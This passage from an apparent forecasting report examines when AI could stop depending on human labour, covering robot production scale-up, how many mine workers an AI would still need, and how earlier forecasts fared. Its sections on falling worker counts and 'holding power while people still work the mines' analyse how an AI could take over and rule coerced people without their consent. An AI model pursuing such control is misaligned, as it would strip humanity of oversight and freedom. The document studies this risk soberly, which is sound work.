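| Lifland and colleagues | AI outperforms top experts at mental work | 35 to 65 percent before 2028 |
| Erdil | Robots do simple tasks at human speed | 2027 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Cotra | Self-sufficient AI | More likely than not by 2036 |
| Lee | Self-sufficient AI | Under 10 percent by 2046, median 2076 |
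| Anthropic | Robots compete on cost in 10 percent of job tasks | About 2066, on past price trends |

### How soon enough robots could exist

Even a perfect robot would have to be made in large numbers. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that production has been doubling every six months. Extending that trend would give about 75 million humanoids in 2031, but they do not trust this extrapolation because current production is tiny and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing, since the robots cannot yet do much useful work.

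Denain and Rivière ask what would happen if, at the end of 2027, robots suddenly became able to do most manual jobs and demand for them surged. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in Western countries. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. Present supply would limit production to about 500,000 humanoids a year even if robot makers bought all of it. Allowing for these limits, they consider 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible if the supply of reducers grows quickly.

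An AI might need many more than one year's production. If production keeps doubling after 2030, the time needed to build a given number is

years = d × log₂(1 + 0.69 × robots needed ÷ (d × yearly production in 2030))

where d is the doubling time in years. The table applies this to the lower range.

| Yearly production at the end of 2030 | Doubling time | Ten million built by | 100 million built by |
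|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million | 1 year | Late 2032 | Mid-2035 |
| 3 million | 2 years | Early 2033 | Early 2038 |
| 1.5 million | 1 year | Mid-2033 | Mid-2036 |
| 1.5 million | 2 years | Mid-2034 | Early 2040 |

These dates exclude robots built before 2031 and make no allowance for wear, which would matter a great deal if Lee is right about weekly breakdowns. They are also based on the assumption, shared by Denain and Rivière, that people run the factories. Capable robots could speed up production by building more robots.

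So even if robots became good enough at the end of 2027, the world would probably not have 100 million of them until the second half of the 2030s. Cotra's ten years would be just long enough to build that many if robots become good enough soon, but ten million would be much easier to build in that time. Mines could therefore depend on people for another decade even if AIs become brilliant researchers in 2027.

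### How many people an AI would still need

Self-sufficiency is an extreme case, and Cotra thinks weaker milestones may matter more for policy. One is a drop in the number of people an AI population needs. She guesses that today's AI depends on tens of millions of people and would like researchers to track how the number falls to 100,000, 10,000 and 1,000.

Another is whether those people need special skills. Cotra imagines a thousand people doing unskilled work while wearing head cameras and earpieces through which an AI tells them what to do. Lee agrees that AI could direct willing workers in this way a decade or more before robots could replace them. Forethought also expects AI-directed human labour, which requires progress only in mental work, to come before fully autonomous robot factories.

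At a mine, such instructions would replace some people but not most. About a fifth of the jobs in American metal mines are in engineering, management and offices, and AI could eventually do much of that work itself. It could also tell an untrained worker which valve to close or which bearing to order. It would help less with a seized bolt, because a camera does not transmit what a mechanic feels through the wrench, so novices would work more slowly and break more parts, at least at first.

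The threat from AI changes as the number of people it needs falls. An AI that needs millions of people cannot safely lose most of humanity, but once a few thousand willing or coerced people are enough, it no longer depends on everyone else.

Lee doubts that a few thousand people could do the odd jobs around millions of robots, as Cotra imagined, because he thinks the jobs are too varied and too scattered. They include climbing telephone poles, crawling under buildings to connect fibres and cutting timber. The person who does the last 1 percent of the work at a mine in Chile cannot also help at a factory in Taiwan. Lee does not know whether millions or hundreds of millions of people would be needed.

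Keeping one person on duty day and night takes about five employees. If an AI economy had 5,000 mines, plants and factories, and each needed one person at all times, it would employ about 25,000 people. With 500 sites, it would need about 2,500. The number of workers needed therefore depends on the size of the AI population as well as on what the robots can do. Lee's argument also assumes that production cannot wait. An AI with a large stockpile could leave a mine idle until a travelling crew arrived, so a few crews could look after many mines.

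At present productivity, though, it takes between 11,000 and 20,000 people to produce a million tonnes a year of copper alone. Reaching Cotra's lower milestones would therefore require either much more automation at mines or an AI that could get most of its metal from scrap.

Cotra expects a period in which nobody can tell whether AI has become self-sufficient. Robots would do most of the work and people would do occasional tasks, but it would be unclear how hard those people were to replace. Workforce statistics could not show whether AI still needed them, because a mine can employ people it could run without.

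### Holding power while people still work the mines

Cotra points out that an AI would not have to be self-sufficient to hold power over people who were still alive. It might become self-sufficient later, using infrastructure that people built for it. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that even AIs with roughly human abilities could come to outnumber people and command more resources. This argument does not require robots to run every mine.

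Human rulers have always depended on miners, farmers and soldiers too, and many have ruled them without their consent. A need for workers therefore cannot by itself prevent an AI takeover.

An AI's need for human miners may still protect them. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, told 80,000 Hours that Western states have treated people well for the last 200 or 300 years because those states needed them. Binder notes that rulers who live on oil money instead of taxes can ignore their people, and often do. On this view, an AI that still needed miners would have a reason to keep them alive and reasonably productive, and miners who acted together would have some bargaining power. Lee's hope that people would refuse to live under an AI's instructions is a political claim rather than a technical one.

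Miners would have less bargaining power than their importance suggests. If they stopped work, stockpiles and scrap could sustain an AI population of fixed size for years, but one that doubled its hardware every year would soon run short of materials. The people who keep power stations and data centres running could put pressure on an AI much sooner. Dependence on miners would therefore limit an AI's growth more than its ability to stay in control.

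### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasts of physical automation have a mixed record, and only a few were specific enough to grade. Driverless haul trucks have the longest history. Thirty-five years after the first tests, at most about 14 percent of the world's large mining trucks ran without drivers, which supports Lee's point about slow adoption. But their use has also grown faster than some forecasts predicted, mainly because of China's purchases.

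Broader forecasts are harder to judge. In 2019, the consultancy Oxford Economics forecast that robots could displace 20 million manufacturing jobs by 2030. Lambert (2024), writing for the consultancy in *AI and robots in 2025*, says that the predicted revolution has arrived, but the consultancy is judging its own forecast and the deadline has not passed. In one ending of the AI 2027 scenario, people start to colonise space around 2030, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. The scenario was deliberately faster than most of its writers expected.

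Forecasts of AI's progress at mental work have been both too fast and too slow. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that AI had progressed at about 65 percent of the pace in their scenario, and later revised that figure to about 75 percent. An earlier forecast by Cotra was too slow. The blogger Scott Alexander, quoted in the comments on the paper's forum version, says she came close on spending and the price of computing. But she expected algorithms to improve by 30 percent a year, and they improved by 200 percent.

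The AI Futures Project's dates also change quickly. In April 2026 its forecasters moved their median dates for AI that matches top experts about a year and a half earlier. In August, even their most aggressive model put the chance of the speed-up they inferred in November at less than 4 percent. These changes are a reasonable response to surprising evidence, but they show that any single date is unreliable. This record also doesn't test how soon a breakthrough in AI would reach mechanics' work, which the forecasts for mines depend on most.

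### What would change their minds

Cotra and Lee both want to watch progress in robotics over the next two or three years, but for different things. Cotra would track the quality of robot hands and the number of humanoid robots made. If hands stayed poor, she would want to know whether $100 million could buy a good one, since that would show whether the obstacle was a lack of knowledge or a lack of profit. She would forecast a later date for the robot route if general-purpose robotics stagnated completely.

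Lee regards humanoids as the most important sign. If their number rose rapidly, even with poor hands, that would suggest he was wrong, particularly if they became cheap and easy to repair. If robotics advanced quickly but companies bought few humanoids, he would conclude that people were keeping an essential role. Cotra gives less weight to a robot's shape. She would count any machine that took over more of the work, and would think progress was slower than expected if neither humanoids nor other machines did.

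Humanoid production has already risen rapidly, which would be evidence against Lee's view if the robots were doing useful work. Most buyers want them for research or marketing, so a better test is whether companies make repeat purchases to use them for work. Cotra would also like someone to map every step in producing AI hardware and record what people and machines do at each. At a mine, that map would have to include the mechanics, because the number of driverless trucks could keep rising for years while the number of people the mine needs hardly changed.
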